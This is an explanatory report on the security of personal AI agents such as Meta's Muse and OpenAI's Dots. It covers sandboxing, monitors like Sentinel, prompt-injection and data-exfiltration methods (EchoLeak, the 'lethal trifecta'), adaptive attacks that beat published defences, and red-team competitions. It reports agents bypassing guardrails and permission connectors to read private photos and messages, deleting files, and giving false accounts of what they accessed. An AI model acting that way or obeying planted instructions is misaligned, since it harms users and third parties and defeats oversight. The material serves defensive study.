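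Warnings also have limits. Altman's advice to give an agent only the access it needs is sensible, but an agent that answers email needs access to email, and the people who write to its user don't see the warning.

### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

Zuckerberg was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies coordinate a slower pace of development. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," Zuckerberg wrote, meaning agents that don't do what their users ask. He argued that companies therefore have a "strong natural incentive" to make their models more aligned (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

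Zuckerberg also expected safety to become a selling point. In his view, trust and alignment are becoming "the most important capabilities" for telling agents apart (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He wrote that companies also face "significant liability" if their systems cause harm (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). He believed every company has "the responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safety allows.

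Mathur reports that Zuckerberg called the use of independent evaluators best practice, said Meta's AI division already used them in several areas, and wanted more of them. He was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, and the quoted passages don't mention publishing evaluations. But the same reasoning counts against a publication rule. If customers and courts already punish carelessness, forcing every company to publish evaluations before release would add delay for little gain.

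Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position at a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He said a company that notices a product isn't safe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He has a commercial interest in speed, since AI companies buy Nvidia's chips. His rule also depends on companies noticing when a product isn't safe.

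The incentive argument works best for faults that a customer can see and trace to the product. Someone whose agent books a non-refundable flat knows which company to blame and can delete the app. Meta also has billions of users on its other services, so a scandal over Muse could cost it far more than Muse earns.

But a customer may never learn about a data leak. If a planted instruction makes the agent forward a customer's bank statements, and a fraudster uses them six months later, the customer has little reason to suspect the agent. People who aren't customers have no subscription to cancel if their private messages end up in someone else's agent.

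When customers intend misuse, their demand can reward developers for making agents less safe. A fraudster who wants to bill a plumbing firm's customers would prefer an agent that does exactly what he asks. Liability might still give the agent's developer a reason to refuse him, if his victims could prove what had happened.

Customers also dislike interruptions. In December, OpenAI advertised that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. This could improve safety, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. But the same commercial pressure could lead developers to remove prompts that people need. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that one Muse user chose "allow always" without realising that his agent would then send his home address to everyone who made an offer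 on his Facebook listing.

Customers can reward the safer product only if they know which one it is, so Zuckerberg's argument would be stronger if companies published comparable safety results.

### How Muse limits the damage

Meta has a better argument than customer pressure because it built Muse on the assumption that the model would sometimes fail. Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at the company, wrote on launch day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta trained the model to watch for prompt injection but designed the rest of the system as though the agent might already be under attack.

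Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a remote server. It has its own browser and storage, and holds the user's files and the credentials for connected services. Some data leaves the machine so that the model can process it and Meta can monitor how the system is running.

Meta also put the harness, the user's working files and any programs the agent runs in a closed compartment, which it calls the runtime cell, and kept security services outside it. The cell handles emails and web pages from strangers, so an attack is most likely to succeed there. An agent with full administrator rights inside the cell would have only ordinary rights on the surrounding machine, and Meta has blocked several low-level functions that could help the agent break out.

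One of the services outside the cell checks the model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. It uses other models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories).

Muse never receives real credentials. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), it works with surrogate tokens that stand in for passwords and payment details. A planted instruction therefore could not make Muse send someone the mailbox password.

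Every interaction with the outside world then passes through Sentinel, a separate check that the agent can't override. In the example of the plumber's bill, suppose the email contains a hidden line telling the agent to send three bank statements to a stranger. The classifiers might catch the line before the model acts on it. If they miss it, the agent still can't reveal the password or read another customer's files. But it may already have the statements, because it needs to read the mailbox to do its job. Sentinel then has to recognise that the user did not want this email sent, even though "please send the statements to our accountant" could look ordinary.

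Separate machines and hidden passwords protect the user even when the model is completely fooled. Sentinel and the classifiers have to make judgements, so their value depends on how often they are wrong.

Meta tested Muse in several ways before launch. Its employees had used it with their own inboxes and calendars since early 2026, though Sheasha concedes that this "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also used AI agents to attack Muse, and ran a private bug bounty, which pays outside researchers who report flaws. On launch day it opened the bounty to everyone. The maximum reward is $300,000, and a prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000.

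Sheasha's summary of this testing gives no number of attacks, no success rate for the red-teaming or the private bounty, and no failure rate for internal use. Most of what the public knows about the employees' experience comes from posts that Reuters saw. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a hijack, which is weak evidence of confidence, since a company that expected hundreds of successful hijacks would be unlikely to offer that much for each. But Meta could pay much less for most reports.

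### How Dots compare

OpenAI published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) when Dots launched on 29 September. It describes a protected workspace for each Dot, secure sign-ins, and a separate check before a Dot acts. Users can also write what OpenAI calls Custom Rules, which can allow an action, block it or hold it for approval.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* calls the separate check auto-review. If an action could affect an account or share information, auto-review compares it with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a Dot can sign in to a website with a saved password without exposing the password to the model.

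A Dot can also look for useful work without being asked. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that in this mode it can read connected sources and save private notes, but can't send messages, change content through plug-ins or control a browser. Custom Rules can't lift these restrictions. The notes create a smaller problem, because at launch users could not view or edit individual memories, and disconnecting an app did not erase what the Dot had already saved from it. Users could delete the memories only by resetting the whole Dot.

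| Safeguard | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | A separate virtual machine for each user | A separate cloud computer for each Dot |
| Passwords | The agent uses stand-ins | The model does not see saved passwords |
| Check before action | Sentinel, on every interaction with the outside world | Auto-review, on actions that could affect accounts or share information |
| Background work | Continues after the user closes the app | Read-only when the Dot is looking for work unasked |
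| Purchases | The user approves | The user approves each one, with a check such as a fingerprint |
| Published safety evidence | Reports on the models | An appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra |

As described, the two products are similar, although Sentinel covers more than auto-review. This could matter because a hijacked agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains the data. Auto-review would catch this only if it treated opening the page as sharing information.

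### Does either agent have its own system card?

Neither agent appears to have one. On launch day, OpenAI added the appendix on Dots to the GPT-6 Astra card, which is a document about the model. Its note on the change describes Dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". For ChatGPT agent, by contrast, OpenAI had reported tests of the product itself, such as a comparison of its factual accuracy with that of a model that could also browse the web.

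The results for GPT-6 Astra are still useful to somebody considering a Dot. In automated tests with malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the model resisted them 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent. Tom's Guide reports that in another set of OpenAI's tests, which used simulated workplaces and the default rules on confirmation, Astra produced outcomes OpenAI classed as misaligned in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were deliberately hard, so a Dot won't necessarily go wrong in 3 per cent of everyday tasks.

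OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected the health scores on 22 September because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. A company can make the same kind of mistake in a private test, where outsiders cannot spot it.

Meta has published safety evidence about its models. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found low rates of deception, but acknowledged that the model was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent. That admission fits the decision to build Muse as though the model might be compromised. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* examines a later version's risk of catastrophic misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Meta says its Safety & Preparedness Reports show how it manages risk, but a report on Muse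 Spark can't show how often Sentinel lets a bad email through.

In October 2026, Meta released a newer model, Muse Wonder, which it plans to bring to the Muse agent, starting with subscribers. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, the model card covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of human control. Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but with them it rated the risk in all three areas as moderate or lower. It also advised having a person confirm any irreversible action.

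Programmers could already use the model when Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". It is unclear whether the report has since appeared.

### Two releases that the developers held back

The best evidence for trusting developers is that their own tests sometimes lead them to delay a release. Meta planned to release Muse in April 2026 but held it back until September to make it more secure, according to Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, in The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*. Zuckerberg cited the delay in his post and said Meta had not asked its competitors to wait too. Five months is a long time to keep a flagship product off a fast-moving market, so the delay probably hurt Meta commercially.

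The delay doesn't show how strict Meta's standard was. Shah said the extra work allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" for safety, security, privacy, model performance and other measures, so some of the five months may have gone into making the product work properly. The Straits Times reported that even in launch week, one employee complained that Muse kept abandoning a job that involved watching for tickets, and Meta's chief technology officer said it kept logging him out.

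Employees were also still reporting security flaws that week. In one case, someone asked the agent to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed private iCloud photos. Shah acknowledged that nobody could promise an agent would never make a mistake, which is fair, since most software is released with known faults. But the public can't tell whether Meta judged the photo flaw acceptable, fixed it in time or learned of it too late.

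OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because the stated reason was safety alone. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI launched Dots the next day on the older GPT-6 Astra, and by early December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Advocates of developer testing would want a company to find a fault, hold the model back and release a later version, as OpenAI did.

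Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision to halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news, but said outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and that the decisions should not depend on a voluntary process alone.

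The main weakness in this evidence, as Barez's concern suggests, is that the public hears about some of the releases a company stops, but not about the ones that go ahead after a bad result. Suppose two companies each test twenty products and hold back one. The first found serious problems in five products, and the second found them only in the one it held back. Both can announce one delay and nineteen launches, so outsiders can't tell them apart.

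The missing information could also favour the developers. A company may cancel products that nobody outside has heard of, in which case its tests stop more releases than the public knows about. OpenAI could make its standard clearer by publishing the rate of misaligned outcomes for GPT-6.1 Astra on the tests where GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent. Outsiders could then compare a result that OpenAI accepted with one that it rejected. An independent reviewer would need to see the results for every planned release, including those that went ahead, to learn how often a company overrules its own tests.

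## The case for limiting what agents can reach

Some security and privacy specialists would advise against connecting a mailbox, a wallet and a web browser to the same agent even if OpenAI and Meta published every test result and the results were good. They argue that as long as a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, a good score shows only that the attacks in the test failed. They would rather limit what an agent can do when an attack succeeds.

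Attackers also adapt to the defences they face. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. One was spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model avoid following instructions in it.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks. He writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that 95 per cent is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If a filter misses one planted email in twenty, and each attempt is independent of the others, a fraudster who sends twenty different emails has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. At the 99.79 per cent resistance that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the fraudster would need about 330 emails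 for an even chance. That is a real improvement, but emails cost almost nothing to send, and a fraudster who learns from failed attempts would need fewer.

### Three ingredients of a theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created. The plumber's bill involves all three. The mailbox contains bank statements, a fraudster can send mail to it, and the agent can send mail out.

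Suppose the fraudster's email tells the agent to forward the last three statements. Taking away any one ingredient stops the theft, at a price.

| What the agent lacks | What happens to the planted instruction | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent may obey, but it has no statements to send | Help with their own mail, files and accounts |
| Untrusted content | The instruction never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers and with the open web |
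| A way to send data out | The agent may find the statements, but can't get them to the fraudster | Sent mail, free browsing and many purchases |

An agent that can't send email can still leak data. Willison points out that any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image, and so can a link the agent offers the user to click. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. According to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, a single email planted instructions that Copilot carried out later, when the recipient asked about something unrelated. The software then loaded an image automatically, which sent the data out without the victim clicking or seeing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

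Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard, and says the companies usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a company can do that only within its own product, and a user may create the dangerous combination by adding a mail tool from one supplier and a browser tool from another, without either supplier knowing. Published evaluations of each tool on its own would miss the danger too.

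Muse has all three ingredients by design, and Sentinel checks the data it sends out. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* mentions a security researcher who found that an attacker could manipulate Muse into sending a user's voice recordings to a hacker's server. This single finding shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do.

Willison's argument covers only the theft of data. A hijacked agent with no way to send data out could still delete files, and an agent can also delete files without an attacker. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Preventing such deletions takes a separate limit on what an agent can delete.

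### What Muse could read on three devices

An agent can have access to more private data than its user thinks. After Muse reminded the Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, a colleague found that Meta had given the agent permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. The tests that Reuters ran with Signal and the AI Now Institute in November 2026 confirmed that Muse could read Signal messages through those notifications.

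Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices in a conversation can read them. But a phone has to decrypt a message to display it. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that an agent with the right permissions can read the text at that point without breaking the encryption.

On a Mac, Muse used accessibility tools, which Apple built for people with disabilities, to navigate to Signal. It then took screenshots of the chats, extracted the text and reproduced the messages in its own app, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Only the iPhone blocked Muse's requests. On the Mac and the Android phone, Muse bypassed the connector, where a user would expect to control access.

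The testers asked Muse for the messages directly, without planting an instruction for it to follow. The results therefore show what a hijacked Muse could access, but not how easily a stranger could hijack it.

In reply, Meta pointed to the permissions users had granted and said that an agent needs to see and interact with people's computers to work for them. The Straits Times reported that Meta's terms of service also hold users responsible for what the agent does. The point about permissions is weakest on Android, where someone who lets Muse read notifications so that it can mention a delayed train also lets it read any private message that appears in a notification.

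Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, called deploying agents with such wide access "technologically reckless". She wants app developers to have a consistent technical way to mark their apps as off-limits to AI agents. Meta and other AI companies would have to honour the mark, and operating system makers would have to enforce it. Signal has since specified that the opt-out should cover screen content, files, notifications and the programming interfaces that agents use, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). Signal also asked for better documentation, because its developers had spent months working out what happens to app data on Android and iOS.

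Two days after the Reuters report, Signal announced blocks of its own. It now prevents screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android it does so when it detects an AI assistant reading the screen. These measures mainly target the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. They don't stop an agent from reading notifications, and Signal can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac. The new blocks therefore wouldn't have stopped either method Muse used in the Reuters tests.

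### The columnist's Messages database

An earlier dispute about Muse is harder to settle. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, had installed it on an iPhone and a Mac, and remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages. On 19 September, it suggested an article based on a private conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app and mentioned a message from his editor about a deadline.

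When Aten asked how it knew, Muse said it had read the notifications on his screen. He then found a record on his Mac indicating that Muse had synced his Messages database as far as row 187,462, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. He could not say how many messages that was, but it was far more than a few notifications.

Meta denied on 30 September that Muse had read the messages without permission. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the user must first give Muse Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets an app access almost everything on the computer, and then switch on the Messages connector. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs conceded that Muse had explained its access wrongly. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did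 not appear in the list of apps that could have it.

In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), Mac app developer Manton Reece describes using test code to try to read the same database on his own machine. macOS blocked the attempt. When he tried to go through another app that had Full Disk Access, the system displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. His tests support Meta's description of how macOS works, but they can't show what was enabled on Aten's Mac in September. Aten may have forgotten an earlier permission or misread the record, or there may have been a bug. Nobody has published a forensic examination that would determine which happened.

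Meta and Aten agree that Muse gave a false account of where it got the information. Users therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it has read. They need a record that the model doesn't write.

### What Apple changed

Apple said in October that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose users' mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. Michael Tsai's *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) quotes a notice in which Apple said it expected the risk to "grow substantially" as agents became more capable. Apple added new controls to a test version of macOS 27.3 in mid-November.

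Before macOS 27.3, a single setting let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. Apple split it into one permission for assistive technology and another for apps that automate other apps. A user can now let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, and can require it to ask every time, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

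Reuters reported that the update effectively closed the route Muse had used to reach Signal on the Mac. It also reported that the new permissions for agents offer similar capabilities with more warnings, so users can still give agents much the same access. The public release was due in December. According to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), the changes apply only to new requests, so anyone who gave an agent broad access earlier has to find the setting and change it.

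Google told Reuters it was considering giving people more control over what they authorise, but added that Android users already have to grant access to notifications deliberately.

Both companies' controls reduce the private data that a successful prompt injection can reach, but they don't stop prompt injection itself. An agent limited to Mail can still leak any bank statements stored there.

### People who never installed the agent

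The sister in the Signal case sent an encrypted message to one person, and an agent she didn't use read it without her consent. Changing her own settings would not have helped, because Signal's protection on one phone doesn't cover the same conversation on the other person's device, as Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* explains.

Muse can also keep notes on people like her. Karan Joshi, a security researcher, got the agent to copy out its internal instructions and gave them to WIRED. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports that the instructions describe an hourly process that can create a page for every person in the user's life, including colleagues and people the user follows online. TIME found that the profiles can cover how people met and what they have disagreed about. According to Business Today's *Meta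 Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, TIME also found that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily delete the original message. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings.

Meta says the notes help Muse do its job, for example by recognising that the sender of an invoice is the plumber who worked on the user's bathroom. An agent that knows the real plumber does have a better chance of spotting a false bill. Each user's notes stay in that user's own virtual machine, and there is no evidence that Meta combines them into one profile of a person who doesn't use Muse. But the plumber, unlike the user, can't read the files.

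Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that this problem is older than AI, because anyone who receives a message can pass it on, but says AI amplifies the risk. A friend who shows someone a message has at least decided to do so, whereas the Meta employee did not know that Muse was reading her sister's messages.

Published evaluations and approval prompts inform the person who installs an agent, so they do little for the other people whose messages are on the device. A limit in the operating system protects everyone whose messages are there. Regulators can also restrict how the data is used later. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, Ireland's data protection authority got X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop training AI on information about third parties that its Grok Bot agent had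 collected.

Other businesses can refuse agents without waiting for Apple, Google or a regulator. Some banks and retailers have blocked them, Reuters reported, and Amazon has banned Muse from shopping on its site. A bank that blocks agents protects its accounts even when a customer has given an agent access, and it does not have to trust the developer's tests. Businesses may also have motives other than security. Axios reports that some services are preparing for large numbers of agents that repeatedly try to get tickets or reservations.

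### Keeping a stranger's text away from the decisions

Some researchers want to let an agent read mail from strangers while preventing that mail from controlling what the agent does. Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL on this principle in 2025, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents another, called FIDES. Both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

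With the plumber's bill, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows.

1. One model, the planner, reads the user's sentence and requests a search of the mailbox.
2. The harness stores the messages in a variable, a named container, and labels it untrusted. The planner sees the name of the variable but not the text.
3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the amount and the account number. The harness stores the answer in another variable with the same label.
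4. The planner requests a payment that uses the stored values. The harness checks the labels against its rules before it pays.

An agent can be split into two models so that the one that reads emails can't send anything. If an email contains a hidden line about forwarding bank statements, the model that reads it can't forward them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a further rule that allows the agent to send data only when every recipient has permission to read it. Neither protection depends on anyone recognising the attack.

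The fraudster can still put a false account number in the email, because the user asked the agent to pay the bill as written. The label lets a rule refuse a payment based on untrusted text or hold it for the user, but someone still has to notice that the number is wrong.

Such controls can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read, tested two such controls on agents that run commands on a computer. Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, cut the rate of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with measurements, so an agent that would have finished 40 tasks in 100 would finish between 10 and 14. A simplified control based on CaMeL caused a smaller drop. Neither control clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, but training a model to resist attacks did.

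That result challenges the view that limits work better than training. But the benchmark used its own adaptations of both controls, and *INFUSE* warns that the findings don't extend to every version of them. The findings are good evidence that a badly fitted control can ruin an agent's performance without protecting it, but only weak evidence about the full CaMeL system.

*Twin Agent* (2026) tries to balance usefulness and security better by splitting the work between two agents. One explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to the other, which acts. In tests on three benchmarks, this preserved much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. Longer hints help the second agent more but also give an attacker more opportunity to manipulate it. The design has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might defeat it.

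### What people want agents for

The main objection to tight limits is that they make agents much less useful. Suppose a parent asks an agent to do whatever the school's latest email requires. That could mean filling in a form, making a payment or sending a reply, and the agent can't choose between them until it reads the email. A system that never lets outside text influence its actions can't do this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works on defences, found that most could not support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way.

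Private data is just as hard to give up. An assistant with access to a birthday party's guest list can book the right table. *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) observes that this useful "context" is also the raw data of a person's life. Removing the agent's access to it would protect the user from theft, but the agent would then lack the information it needs to book the right table.

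Asking the user each time is a possible compromise, but Meta's executives told Axios that people who face constant requests start approving them by reflex. Early testers of Apple's new indicator were already complaining that they couldn't hide it. Tighter controls also affect software unrelated to agents. Tsai, who writes Mac apps, says all but one of his use Full Disk Access, often because macOS offers no narrower permission. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, and it can't request access to the mail alone.

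His complaint suggests that narrower permissions could serve both sides. An agent that pays bills needs only messages from a few suppliers and a way to pay them. Axios reports that users can already restrict a Muse permission to one task, one service or a period of time. This works best for routine jobs that the user can describe in advance, unlike the school's email.

Limits can also change with what the agent is doing. For example, a Dot looks for work unasked in a read-only mode, which leaves an attacker few ways to get data out. But the notes it saves in this mode remain when it returns to ordinary work and can send mail again. If those notes contain a planted instruction, the Dot might follow it then, and a test of the background mode alone would not catch this.

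## Which tests should precede release, and whether testing the model covers the product

An agent that can pay the plumber's bill might send out false bills for a fraudster, obey an instruction hidden in an email, pay a second bill that nobody mentioned, or pay the right one without asking first. Researchers and developers have tests for each of these failures. They also test whether the most capable models could help somebody break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Those abilities have nothing to do with household bills, but they come with the same model.

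Most of these tests run the model with a few simulated tools. Far fewer run the finished product, with its memory, connectors and approval rules, and people disagree about how much the difference matters.

### Requests that an agent should refuse

AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task for its own user. The tester gives the model tools and a malicious request that takes several steps, and the model fails if it complies. The 14 per cent that xAI reported for Grok 4 in 2025 came from this test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight agent benchmarks and lists AgentHarm as covering ordinary tool calls, but not coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen. AgentHarm also has no regular updates.

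OpenAI uses its own scenarios, and for GPT-6 Astra it scored the model's actions as well as its final reply. This is sensible because an agent could send out the false bills and then write a refusal. The company reports that Astra handled requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The older card for ChatGPT agent is more specific about financial tasks. OpenAI found that the agent refused 97 per cent of forbidden financial tasks, such as gambling, but only 89 per cent of the high-stakes tasks it was also meant to refuse, such as bank transfers. One version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, refused 98 per cent of the high-stakes tasks. OpenAI still released ChatGPT agent, with other safeguards around the model.

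Tests like these can miss harm that the user splits into innocent-looking steps. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, give the example of ransomware, which amounts to listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. An administrator might do any of these on a normal day. The fraudster with the plumbing firm's mailbox could ask for a customer list on Monday, an invoice template on Tuesday and a mailing on Wednesday. A tester who scored each request separately would find nothing wrong.

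### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

AgentDojo tests whether a model working on a harmless request will follow a malicious instruction hidden in something a tool returns, such as an email. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the instruction. AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, which make it easy to run and let developers compare models. But Kurakin and colleagues write that such attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, so a good score on them is now weak evidence that a model can resist attack.

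A fraudster whose first false invoice fails can reword it and try again, keeping whatever seemed to bring the agent closer to paying. A developer whose agent blocks all 500 old attacks in a test has therefore learned little about whether it will block a new one, especially if the model saw similar attacks in training.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the difference on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version a language model rewrote the promising attacks, and in another the attacking model learned from its successes. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human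 attackers.

The original reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text). The adaptive attack succeeded against these two more than 95 per cent of the time. The human competitors found 265 attacks that beat spotlighting and 178 that beat sandwiching.

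Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how little would be enough to break each defence, so their figures do not predict how well an ordinary fraudster would do. The figures do show that the defences' good results in the original evaluations were due more to weak attacks than to strong defences.

Studies from 2026 found the same pattern, but the size of the gap varied widely. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, raised the attack success rate against the DRIFT defence from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent on one small OpenAI model and from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. These are large relative increases, but DRIFT still stopped most attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on a much smaller model succeeded up to 50 per cent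 of the time against defences that had done well on the fixed list.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method for training models to resist planted instructions, and reports an adaptive attack that in most cases never came close enough to success to learn anything. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence that the defence worked, and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

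The newest results come from Google DeepMind, which attacked its own models and three Chinese ones. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to get the model to make a tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text meant to make the model record a blood pressure reading. Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario in pairs, sharing notes and copying each other's best attempts. Together they had up to 320 tries, and the model failed the scenario if any of them succeeded.

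| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted: weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Scenarios resisted: strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Scenarios resisted: strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

A stronger attacker with more tries succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios. A buyer who saw only the model's result against the weaker attacker would think that Google had solved the problem.

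The experiment may make the products look weaker than they are, because Google switched off the defences outside the model and most of the planted instructions were harmless. A model that obeyed a harmless instruction might still have refused to send off bank statements. But in a smaller experiment with the outer defences on and AgentDojo's scenarios, a different attacker hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases within 25 tries. Google's findings are easier to believe because it had little to gain from publishing bad results about its own models.

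Developers also measure resistance to attacks differently. OpenAI's 99.79 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is an average over single attempts, while Google's 66 per cent is the share of scenarios in which the model withstood every attempt in a series. By the same arithmetic that gave a fraudster an even chance after about 330 emails, a model with OpenAI's score would withstand all of 320 attempts about half the time. A company could therefore describe much the same level of protection as 99.79 per cent or as 51 per cent. The two companies used different attacks, so these figures don't show that Astra is weaker than Gemini 4 Argon.

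### Paying people to attack agents

The largest public test of this kind in 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make an agent break its rules. The test's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They could attack the agent directly in the chat or plant text for it to find. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model repeatedly broke its rules in every kind of job.

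Attackers succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions when they used planted text, compared with 5.7 per cent when they attacked through the chat. A session could contain many attempts, and about 3.4 per cent of all attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly every job within 10 to 100 tries.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a harder follow-up, in which an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted line gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

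In this competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent). These rates are much lower than the other competition's 27.1 per cent, but they are measured per attempt and count only concealed attacks as successes, so comparing the two competitions doesn't show how much agents improved. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

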